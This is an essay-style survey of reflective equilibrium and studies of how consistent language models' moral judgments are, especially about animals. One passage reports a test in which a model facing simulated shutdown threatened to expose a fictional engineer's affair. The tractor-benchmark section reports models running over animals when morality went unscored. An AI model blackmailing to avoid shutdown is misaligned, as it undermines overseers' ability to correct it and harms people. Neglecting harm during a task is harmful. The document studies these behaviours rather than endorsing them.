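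Beisbart and Brun propose using separate theories to determine when intuition is reliable, as we do for memory and perception. This is sensible, but it leaves most of the difficult questions to those theories, and some psychological findings are discouraging. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which professional philosophers' moral judgments depended on the order and wording of the cases. Neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

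### Judgments that suit the person who makes them

The claim that killing pigs for food is fine does not easily meet Rawls's conditions, because people who eat pork stand to lose something if it is false and so are not disinterested. There is also evidence that such interests affect what people think, since meat eaters in the mind-denial experiments rated an animal's mind a little lower when they were about to eat meat.

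Excluding these judgments would lead Anna to stop eating pork. Without her claims about pigs and cows, she starts with only three judgments: that capacities decide whether a being is protected, that killing Tom is wrong, and that killing dogs is wrong. The theory that a pig has enough capacity for protection keeps all three with one rule, so it gets a perfect score whatever the weights.

A defender of eating pork could fairly object that a belief can benefit someone and still be true. Everyone benefits from the belief that murder is wrong, for example. The defender could add that a strict ban on self-interested judgments would also exclude the claim about Tom, because anyone might suffer brain damage and need the same protection. If Anna owns a dog, the ban would exclude her judgment about dogs too, leaving her with one claim and nothing to adjust it to. Vegetarians have a stake too, since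 someone who has avoided pork for twenty years would not want to learn that it was pointless.

It seems better to reduce the weight of a judgment according to the evidence that self-interest shaped it. The small drop in the mind ratings is a reason to trust meat eaters' judgments about pigs somewhat less, but not to ignore them. The experiments did not measure how much a lifetime of eating meat might distort a person's judgment.

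The same bias can enter through beliefs about facts. Someone who believes that pigs feel very little, partly because they like pork, may offer this belief as independent support for eating pigs, unknowingly breaking Daniels's independence constraint. Mistakes of this kind are easier to correct than mistakes in moral judgment, because even researchers who like pork can test how pigs respond to injury.

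### Why careful people still end up apart

If everyone who used the method carefully reached the same equilibrium, we might worry less about where they started. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used simulated people to test whether they would. The simulation guaranteed that each person would reach an equilibrium, and they counted how many different equilibria a group of ten reached.

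Each case in the simulation is a string of yes-or-no features. A person's rule has a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features on which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. The person also has intuitions to accept or reject some of the cases. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the person can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case.

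An example about animals shows how this can lead two people to different views. Suppose the features are whether a being is human, can suffer, can plan, and lives in someone's home. Two friends take an ordinary adult human at home as their central case (yes, yes, yes, yes) and protect any being that differs from it on at most one feature. This covers Tom, who can't plan but has the other three. Then they consider a pet dog, which differs on two features, and both feel strongly that it should be protected too.

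| | First friend | Second friend |
|---|---|---|
| Change made for the dog | Allows differences on two features | Moves the central case to a human at home who can't plan |
| Adult human at home | Protected | Protected |
| Tom | Protected | Protected |
| Pet dog | Protected | Protected |
| Laboratory chimpanzee that can suffer and plan | Protected | Not protected |

The friends started with the same rule, considered the same cases and had the same intuition about the dog. They now disagree about the chimpanzee because they changed the rule in different ways to fit that intuition, and reflective equilibrium permits both changes.

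Longer strings allow more ways to diverge. With five features, there are 128 possible equilibria, not counting the trivial ones in which a person accepts everything or nothing. When the ten simulated people began with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. They agreed more when they all began with the same rule, and most when they also considered the cases in the same order, resolved conflicts in similar ways and agreed on which features mattered most. Even then, some groups reached more than one equilibrium. Strong intuitions about many cases reduced agreement, because every conflict between an intuition and a rule was another chance to choose differently.

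The simulated people never spoke to each other, which is the main reason not to apply the result directly to real communities. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that communication would help people agree, as it seems to in courts, where judges try to rule consistently with earlier decisions, but they did not test this. Their results suggest that the people who wrote the texts in a collection would probably still disagree even if each had reflected carefully and reached an equilibrium.

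### Labels that predict one another

Researchers have developed a procedure for language models that resembles reflective equilibrium in some ways. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, in 2025 as a way to fine-tune a pretrained model without any labels from people. The model labels a set of examples itself, and a search procedure looks for the set of labels that fit together best. The score has two parts:

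score = Σᵢ log P(labelᵢ | exampleᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − penalty for contradictions.

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. Suppose the examples include the claims "It's rude to read someone's diary" and "It's rude to open someone's mail". If the model has labeled the diary claim true, it will probably predict the same label for the mail claim, so labeling the mail claim false would lower the score. The second part penalizes logical conflicts, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true.

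There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with a few random labels. It then labels a new example or changes an existing label, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, so that it is less likely to get stuck with a mediocre set. Afterward, researchers can fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

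ICM is like reflective equilibrium in that judgments support one another and any of them can change. But ICM has no separate principles, and because the first labels are random, it has no starting commitments. What the model learned in pretraining determines which labels seem to belong together.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgments, using four models that had only been pretrained: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. One test used 2,024 items from Norm Bank, the collection of crowdsourced judgments used to train Delphi. Another used the ETHICS benchmark, which has separate parts for everyday morality, duties, justice and utilitarianism.

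On Norm Bank, the ICM labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time for all four models. The chat versions of the same models, which developers had fine-tuned to be helpful assistants, matched the human labels less often. Without ICM, the small Llama model did only slightly better than chance. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM labels gave slightly better results than fine-tuning on human labels.

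Mistral's accuracy on the everyday morality part of ETHICS rose from 67% to 96%, but on the utilitarian part it rose only from 49% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that weighing consequences is hard for current models. In their example of a utilitarian item, the model has to choose which of two afternoons with a younger brother was more pleasant, one that ended in giggles or one that ended in a quiet nap. People could reasonably disagree about that, so part of the difficulty may lie in the questions.

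They also tested for social bias with the 8,094 human rights statements that Jiang and colleagues had used to test Delphi. The pretrained models gave the wrong answer on 11.97% of the statements on average, the chat models on 9.85%, and ICM on 4.1%. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Delphi, which learned from human labels, had failed even less often than ICM. The models are too different for a close comparison, but Delphi's result is a reason not to conclude that human labels cause the bias.

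### What agreement with people can't show

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have moral reasoning abilities that ICM can bring out. Their results show that the models had learned a great deal about what people judge to be right and wrong, and could use it without seeing any of the benchmark's labels. But "what most people would call wrong" and "what is wrong" would produce nearly the same labels on these tests. ICM searches for a pattern that makes the labels predict one another, and the researchers did not specify which of the two it should find.

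The scores can't distinguish corrections from errors either. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and the people who labeled it made the same moral mistake on ten of them. A model that copied all their labels would score 100%, while one that corrected the ten mistakes and agreed with people about everything else would score 90%. ICM agrees with people 81% of the time, and some of the remaining 19% could in principle be corrections, though most are probably ordinary errors. To find out, someone would have to go through the disagreements and decide who was right, using a moral standard that did not come from the crowd.

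The human rights test has such a standard, because its answers come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A model that had picked up a prejudice would lose points even if most people shared it. This makes the drop to 4.1% better evidence of moral improvement than the Norm Bank score. But the test covers only groups of humans, and no declaration about animals has enough support to serve as an answer key.

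We can only infer what ICM would do with the claims about Tom and the pig. Its penalty for contradictions applies to conflicts that the procedure can recognize, such as a pair of opposite rankings. It would miss the conflict between protecting Tom and eating pork unless someone had added the premises that connect them. The labels for "It's fine to eat pork", "It's fine to eat beef" and "It's fine to eat lamb" also predict one another very well. The search could settle on accepting all three while condemning cruelty to animals, because those judgments often go together in the text that the model learned from. Looking for coherence in this way might well make the widespread habit of eating meat look more principled than it is.

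### Proposals to align models this way

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) argues that developers already use something close to wide reflective equilibrium and should do so more deliberately. In this comparison, pretraining text supplies raw moral opinions, full of prejudice and contradiction. Human ratings and carefully chosen examples are more like considered judgments, and the trained model's response patterns serve as principles. Retraining the model on the bad behavior that testers provoke is like revising a philosophical theory after a counterexample.

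Brophy's main criticism concerns Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, then trains on the results. As Brophy described it in May 2025, the principles shaped the model's answers, but a troubling answer did not lead to a change in the principles. Reflective equilibrium requires revision in both directions. Brophy suggests that developers let models revisit their principles as new cases arise, or have several models with different ethical outlooks debate one another. These ideas are preliminary, and Brophy reports no experiments with them.

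The advice to revise principles in light of cases is good, but the comparison with reflective equilibrium is looser than it looks. Brophy treats a constitution as partly principles and partly background theory. Daniels wanted background theories to have independent support, whereas a constitution is a set of instructions from the developer, as Brophy acknowledges. It is also unclear whether the ratings count as considered judgments. A rater who eats pork has a personal stake when judging an answer about eating pigs, so that rating does not meet Rawls's conditions.

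Raters also don't take part in the adjustment. Philosophers who use surveys of public opinion to build theories face the same difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They change their principles to fit the public's judgments, but the public never hears the principles or gets a chance to reconsider. A rater who learned that their answers about Tom and about pigs conflict might want to change one of them. If developers showed raters the conflict and asked, they would learn which claim people give up, which they can't learn from ordinary ratings.

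Some failures would remain even if the principles were excellent. Brophy discusses a May 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing a simulated shutdown, threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. Brophy treats this as a sign that the model's values were out of equilibrium. But the model could equally have had a sound principle against blackmail and failed to follow it, as in the case of the shopper's cheap chicken. Revising the principle would not fix that failure.

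Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, sees some promise in using models to assist human reflection. They can compare principles, invent counterexamples and point out conflicting judgments faster than a person could. But Neuman warns that they may produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains". Training often rewards a model for acknowledging every perspective and recommending compromise, so a calm and balanced answer may reflect what raters liked more than any resolution of the problem. Neuman argues this without measuring how often it happens.

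For example, when a user points out the conflict between protecting Tom and eating pork, a model might reply that every being deserves respect, that food traditions matter to people, and that higher-welfare farming is a good step forward. This reply doesn't resolve the contradiction because it doesn't give up any of the four claims, though many readers would find it wise.

One of Neuman's proposals for studying fairness could help expose such answers. It is to describe invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, purely by their circumstances, so that a model can't fall back on what people usually say about familiar groups. A researcher could similarly describe an animal with a pig's capacities under a made-up name and ask whether it is fine to farm it for meat. If the model's objection disappears when the researcher changes the name to "pig", its general statements about respecting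 every being don't determine its answers about pigs.

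## How consistent language models' moral judgments are

Replacing "pig" with a made-up name is one of many ways to test whether a model's moral judgments are consistent. Each test keeps something the same, such as the facts of a case or an ethical principle, and changes something else. A model can pass one test and fail another, just as a person can consistently say that honesty matters and still cheat on their taxes.

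### The same case in different words

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how stable models' verdicts on such stories are. The researchers gave 2,939 stories to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Another model then rewrote each story in eleven ways that kept the central conflict, and the four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the new versions. For a smaller set of stories, the researchers changed the models' instructions instead.

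| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to sway the judge | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate message | 22.5% |
| The model got the story with no instructions | 55.0% |

Models sometimes change their verdicts on an identical story. When each model judged the original stories three times, its verdicts disagreed on 4% to 13% of them, depending on the model, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat most of the 7.5% as noise. Their comparison slightly favors the models, because they called a story unstable if any of the three verdicts differed but compared the single verdict on a rewritten story with the majority of the three. A fourth verdict on the original story would probably differ from that majority less often,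 so trivial edits may have a small effect beyond the noise.

Changing the point of view clearly affected the models' judgments. Some of these versions described the narrator in the third person, and others kept the first person but dropped the forum's usual phrases. The events were the same, and few people asking for advice would expect the answer to depend on the point of view. Still, a careful judge might have some reason to treat the accounts differently, because people tend to describe their own quarrels in a flattering way, while a third-person account seems to come from a neutral witness.

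A single sentence could also change the verdict. One narrator tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety, and he ended his account by asking whether he was in the wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. In another version, he ended by saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong, and three models switched to blaming him. He treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions, though a reader might find him less considerate in the second.

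Verdicts changed mostly in hard cases. Those that blamed everyone or no one changed much more often than those that blamed only the other person, which rarely changed. People probably waver over the same stories. Still, 58% of the verdict changes caused by rewriting a story reversed the judgment of whether the narrator had done wrong.

The biggest effect came from giving a model the story alone, as someone looking for advice might. The models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict, but in 9.2% when they could answer freely. Part of this difference comes from sorting the free answers into categories, on which two human readers agreed only 66% of the time. The rest suggests that models find fault mostly when asked to. The form of the request seems to select which moral judgment a model gives, much as genre does in the passages about pigs.

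Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a similar test. They were most likely to recheck their conclusions on the stories where their verdicts were least stable, so rechecking seems to indicate that a case is difficult more than it makes the verdicts consistent.

### Different questions under one ethical theory

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions within a single ethical theory. They gave four dilemmas to three small models (7 to 20 billion parameters). In one dilemma, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes up each morning asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. For each dilemma, the researchers wrote three prompts in the language of duties, three in the language of outcomes and three in the language of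 virtues. They used Gemini models to help translate the answers into formal logic, then checked each pair within a set of three for conflicts.

Their headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from the duty-based prompts about the woman with dementia, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all dilemmas and theories, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

Even 18% may be too high, because the prompts support opposite conclusions. In one, lying to the mother breaks a universal duty to tell the truth, while in another, telling her the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect her. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to lying in the first and telling the truth in the second. Duty-based ethics includes both duties and doesn't always settle which takes priority, so a model could apply the theory faithfully and still give different answers.

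Nokhiz and colleagues also use a strict standard for consistency. The Llama model's answers to these two prompts both lean toward the comforting lie, but they count as conflicting because one makes the right choice depend on motives and consequences, and the other on weighing honesty against harm. Most readers would probably think both answers express the same view.

### Stated values and particular verdicts

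In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' judgments of particular acts match the values they endorse. For example, someone who says that fairness matters a great deal should also condemn an athlete who takes a shortcut in a marathon. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about values such as care, fairness and loyalty, along with 68 short descriptions of particular wrongs, and had each model answer both up to 200 times.

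Within each set of questions, the models were about as consistent as people. But the models' stated values explained at most about 10% of the variation in their verdicts, compared with 17% to 38% in people. Nunes and colleagues concluded that the models behaved as hypocrites.

That conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers. People's answers vary because people have different values, so a researcher can check whether those who care more about fairness also condemn cheating more. But GPT-4's 200 sets of answers all came from one model. If a model gave fairness the top rating and condemned the runner every time, it would be perfectly consistent, but its stated values couldn't explain any variation in its verdicts because the verdicts wouldn't vary. Claude 2.1 came close to this. When the questionnaire came first, it answered each of the 30 items the same way in every run. To detect hypocrisy,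 researchers would have to compare how strongly a model endorses fairness with how harshly it judges cheating, or compare many different models.

Later research has looked inside the models. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity of 14 models as they read short moral scenarios. For each value, they subtracted the average activity for other scenarios from the average for scenarios about that value:

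v = average(fairness scenarios) − average(other scenarios).

Adding the vector v to a model's activations while it answered shifted its judgments about fairness predictably. Models with only pretraining already distinguished the values internally. These results make it less likely that models merely copy moral phrases. But they don't show that a model's verdicts follow from the principles it states, because a model might represent fairness and still judge unfairly, as a person can.

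### Preferences across many choices

If a model prefers a parrot to a kayak and a kayak to a bicycle, it should also prefer the parrot to the bicycle. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models for this kind of consistency. They made the models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500 short descriptions, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property.

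If a model chose by flipping a coin, any three outcomes would form a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome a score, called its utility, that could vary somewhat from one choice to the next. If outcome x has an average utility of μₓ and a variance of σₓ², and likewise for y, the model should choose x over y with probability

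Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x scores one point higher on average and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. These scores predicted the choices of large models better than those of small ones, and the researchers concluded that models develop value systems as they grow.

They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, which is a sensible way to remove a bias toward one position. With this method, though, a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent rather than inconsistent.

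An orderly ranking can still violate a principle. The researchers estimated how many lives of one kind a model would trade for another by fitting a curve to each kind:

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. If two kinds have the same a, then N₁ lives of the first are worth N₂ of the second when a ln N₁ + b₁ = a ln N₂ + b₂, which gives

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a).

By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. If it does, its choices are consistent with one another but contradict what it says about them.

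The lack of circles in a model's rankings also can't show which rule the model follows, because several rules can produce the same ranking of humans, dogs and pigs.

In a newer study, *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and again the more capable models made circular choices less often. But when the models could choose which of two questions to answer, all 20 tended to avoid those asking for an ethical judgment. This raises doubts about what the consistency means, because tests that demand a verdict make models do something they often avoid when they have a choice.

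Models are less consistent when they have to give amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models estimate what a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock should be willing to pay $20 to exchange the clock for the lamp. No single set of utilities could summarize the models' estimates well. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, though, so their own preferences could still be consistent.

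The rankings may also have little influence on what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models rank policies and the saving of lives that differed by nationality, religion or animal species. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking. The models then wrote essays, translations and other texts for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Language models judging the entries preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

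Urging the models to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve. Their equal effort counts against treating the rankings as goals that drive a model's behavior in general, but it doesn't make the rankings meaningless, since a good translator works equally hard for every client. However, Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence for treating them as goals. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

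### What models do when animals are at stake

A model's stated values may not predict its behavior. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models stated almost identical values but often behaved inconsistently with them. The most direct evidence about animals comes from tests in which a model acts for someone who never mentions animal welfare.

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for enthusiastic tourists. The options included a bullfight in Seville, a camel ride in Morocco and a marine park in Orlando, as well as alternatives that did not exploit animals. Booking at random would have avoided exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 19%.

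These scores are not as bad as they look, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful outing the closest match to each request. A human travel agent who went only by what the tourist asked for might also do worse than chance, but nobody has tested human agents on these cases.

The differences between outings are more informative. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but the Orlando marine park only 1% of the time. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2% of the time. Differences in the animals' capacities can hardly explain the gap between the two marine outings. The models tended to avoid an activity more when a larger share of public discussion about it concerned animal welfare (a correlation of 0.58), which is what we would expect if they had learned how people usually write about each activity.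 But the correlation is based on only thirteen outings, and the researchers could not examine the models' training text.

The models avoided animal exploitation 17 to 77 percentage points more often when the prompt described the travel company as caring about animals. A human employee would also book differently for such a company, so this change isn't necessarily inconsistent. But it shows that many of the models could identify the harmful outings and still booked them when the prompt didn't mention animals.

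In a second test, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took two units of fuel out of about two hundred. One version of the instructions listed the driver's morality among the things that would count toward the score, without defining it, and the other left morality out.

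| Model | Animals driven over when morality counted | Animals driven over when the instructions left it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |

The models avoided nearly all the rocks, which used up fuel when hit, so they understood the controls. Their reasoning changed along with their choices. When the score included morality, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig is a living creature and that sparing it was worth the fuel. When the score left morality out, the same model called a pig in the same place "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free".

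Both versions included an instruction to act as though the shift were real, but the models may still have treated it as a game, in which many people who love animals would also run over a pig for points. The test therefore can't show what these models would do with a real tractor, but it does show that a model's answers to ethical questions about pigs are a poor guide to how it acts when its task is to harvest corn.

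The effect of the moral instruction was also easy to weaken. In the version that mentioned morality, adding four lines about how to drive the tractor raised the share of animals driven over from about 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Other text of the same length had no such effect. Turning off Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning raised its share from 4.5% to 94.3%. The amount of fuel needed to go around the animals also affected some models. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when going around took one unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took eight.

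Mentioning morality did not clearly change how much corn the models took from a neighbor's field. Brazilek and colleagues suggest this is because the game stopped the driver at every animal to offer a choice, but never did so for theft. A model may be able to apply a moral principle but still fail to notice a situation that calls for it.

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and over boars more often than pigs. Domestic pigs descend from wild boar, and there is little reason to think their minds differ enough to justify treating them differently. A more likely explanation for the difference is that farm pigs belong to somebody. Some vegetarians similarly distinguish between dairy cows and beef cows.

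### Whether models condemn speciesism

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) examined models' attitudes to animals more directly, in three studies of models from 2025 and earlier. In the first, 17 models classified 1,003 statements, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket or for the thrill of shooting a pheasant. On average, they labeled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. They labeled statements about fur wrong most often (49%), followed by those about hunting (38%), leather (30%) and meat (28%). Newer models did not reliably label more statements wrong. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet did so for 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements.

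The gap between 86% and 34% does not necessarily make the model inconsistent, even though it looks like hypocrisy. Someone can agree that a remark favors humans over animals and also think, as Bernard Williams did, that favoring humans is defensible. The two answers would conflict only if the model also held that speciesism is always wrong.

The wording of the task may have widened the gap. It is not obviously wrong for a user to say that their boots are durable, even if the leather came from a mistreated animal, so a model could accept the remark and still object to how the animal was treated. The 86% is also hard to interpret because every statement in the collection was speciesist. A model that applied the label to everything would have scored 100%, even if it could not tell speciesist statements from others.

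In the second study, Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven models three tests that psychologists had used on people. On the seven-point Speciesism Scale, American adults averaged about 3.6. The models expressed less speciesism, scoring between 1.8 and 3.3.

In the sinking-boat dilemmas, by contrast, the models nearly always saved one human over any number of dogs or pigs, up to a hundred, and did so more consistently than adults did. This is compatible with a low score on the scale, because someone can reject the claim that humans may use animals however they like and still put human lives first in an emergency.

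The third test separated species from mental capacity. A human and a chimpanzee, or two members of the same species, were dying of the same disease, and there was only enough medicine for one. The descriptions gave each patient high or low cognitive capacity, but gave both the same capacity to suffer.

- When the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, all seven models chose the midpoint of the scale, meaning that it was equally right to save either.
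- When the chimpanzee was more capable, five models favored the chimpanzee and two chose the midpoint.
- When the human was more capable, six models favored the human, more strongly than people did.
- When both patients belonged to the same species, nearly all the models favored the more capable one.

People had favored the human regardless of the chimpanzee's capacities, so the models were less speciesist than people on this test. The models also gave much more weight to cognitive ability than people did.

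In the third study, four models were asked to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. They went along with the phrase 59.4% of the time on average when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. They used euphemisms in 53.8% of the texts about farmed animals and 22.2% of those about the other animals, and justified the violence in 19.4% and 0.6% respectively. The models differed, however, and Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to 71.1% of the prompts about farmed animals.

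### Which rule fits the answers

We can compare these results with the five rules for treating animals and humans. Since a model has no species, we treat priority for one's own species as priority for humans.

| Rule | Saves one human before a hundred dogs or pigs | No preference between an equally capable human and chimpanzee | Saves a more capable chimpanzee before a human | Writes about killing pigs but not dogs |
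|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for equal suffering | Fits only if a human loses over a hundred times as much by dying | Fits | Fits if the chimpanzee loses more by dying | Does not fit |
| Capacity ranking | Fits if a human's greater capacities count for enough | Fits | Fits | Fits only if dogs are much more capable |
| Capacity threshold | Fits if dogs and pigs are below the line | Fits | Fits if the line falls between the two | Fits only if the line falls between dogs and pigs |
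| Priority for humans | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not explain the difference |
| Separate rules for pets, livestock and people | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

A capacity ranking explains the three rescue results most easily. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest something similar, that models save humans because they assume humans are more capable. But a capacity ranking can't easily explain why models write about killing pigs but refuse to write about killing dogs, or why they drive over boars more often than pigs. Separate rules for each kind of animal explain those results better.

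Perhaps the models learned more than one rule and use whichever suits the prompt. A dilemma that lists each patient's mental capacities resembles a philosophy exercise, and philosophers often base moral arguments on such capacities. A phrase about processing a chicken resembles the start of a farm manual. As with the pig passages, a model trained on both kinds of text would predict both well by continuing each in its usual way.

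The refusals might reflect the law or a company's policy and reveal little about the moral status a model gives to dogs. Developers train models to turn down certain requests, and killing dogs or dolphins is illegal in many places where killing pigs is not.

The disease dilemmas may exaggerate capacity's influence on models' choices. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that naming a feature in the prompt may itself make a model give it weight. A model told that one patient had green eyes and the other brown might have weighed eye color too. The researchers propose testing features that plainly don't matter.

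This objection is weaker for the cases where the two patients had equal capacities. The prompt then mentioned no difference between them except species, and none of the models based its choice on species. But the instructions stressed that the two were mentally equal, which could have led the models to treat them equally. These psychological tests were probably also in the models' training text, so the models may have learned which answers researchers consider unprejudiced.

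The models did not follow a single pattern. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score of the seven on the Speciesism Scale, yet it never favored the more capable patient in the disease dilemmas. This and its choices in the boat dilemmas fit a capacity threshold that humans and chimpanzees meet and dogs and pigs do not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored the human when the human was more capable but chose the midpoint when the chimpanzee was more capable. None of the five rules predicts that combination, which looks more like a compromise between ranking by capacity and putting humans first.

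## How far a trained moral value spreads to new cases

Researchers testing a commercial model rarely know what text it learned from, so they can't trace its answers about animals to particular documents. They can instead train a model on known text and then ask it about cases the text doesn't mention. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used this method to study concern for animals in *Alignment midtraining for animals*.

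### Teaching a model to care about animals

Midtraining is extra training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to write about 2,500 documents such as institutional reports. They filled in a template from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 kinds of document and 7 styles of reasoning. According to the template, researchers had found that teaching an AI to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant also leads it to care about beings other than humans. The documents described organizations that took welfare into account and did better as a result, but never told the reader to care about animals.

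Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on these documents. They trained another copy on a similar number of short exchanges in which a user asks about an animal and an assistant gives a compassionate answer.

The test used to compare the two copies is called ANIMA, short for Animal Norms In Moral Assessment. Its 26 questions cover farming, wildlife, research, city planning and encounters with unfamiliar or fictional species. Another language model marks each answer as a pass or a fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply. These include whether the answer acknowledges evidence that an animal can feel pain, and whether it takes precautions with unfamiliar beings that might be sentient. Control questions test whether the model extends its concern to things that plainly can't feel anything, which it shouldn't. A model that refuses to discuss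 animals scores badly.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary examples unrelated to animals, as a developer would before releasing an assistant.

| When they gave the test | Copy trained on documents | Copy trained on exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ordinary fine-tuning | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 ordinary examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 ordinary examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

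The documents worked far better at first, but after 5,000 ordinary examples the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Brazilek and Tidmarsh write in their list of contributions that the documents produced robust increases that survive later fine-tuning, but these scores better fit their abstract, where they write that the advantage disappears after 5,000 examples.

Forgetting explains only some of the results in the table. The copy trained on exchanges gained ten points from examples that never mentioned animals, and the other copy recovered slightly. ANIMA seems to partly measure how well a model answers questions of any kind. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score of a Llama model with no animal training from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%.

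It is also hard to tell why the documents worked better, because the model trained on about 27 times as much text in that condition (5.12 million tokens of documents, compared with 0.19 million tokens of compassionate answers). Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and say they are comparing two whole training methods, not just two formats.

The grading may also be biased, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the training documents and graded the answers. Models trained on Gemini's documents scored 46.7% on ANIMA, compared with 38.4% when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the documents from the same template and 37.3% when Grok-4-Fast did. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini writes better training data, but Gemini may also give higher grades to answers that resemble its own writing. They have not yet compared its grades with those of human experts.

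### From animals to humans

The animal documents never mentioned humans, so Brazilek and Tidmarsh could check whether the concern extended to people. They compared a model trained on these documents with one trained on documents about urban density, a subject with similar politics. On a 15-question test, the model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for humans, both before and after ordinary fine-tuning. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

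This is good evidence that a trained value can spread beyond its subject, although this was an easy case. The documents repeated phrases such as "sentient beings", which include humans, and the model had already learned from pretraining that people matter. It might be harder for a value to spread from dogs to shrimp, because most text about shrimp is about cooking them.

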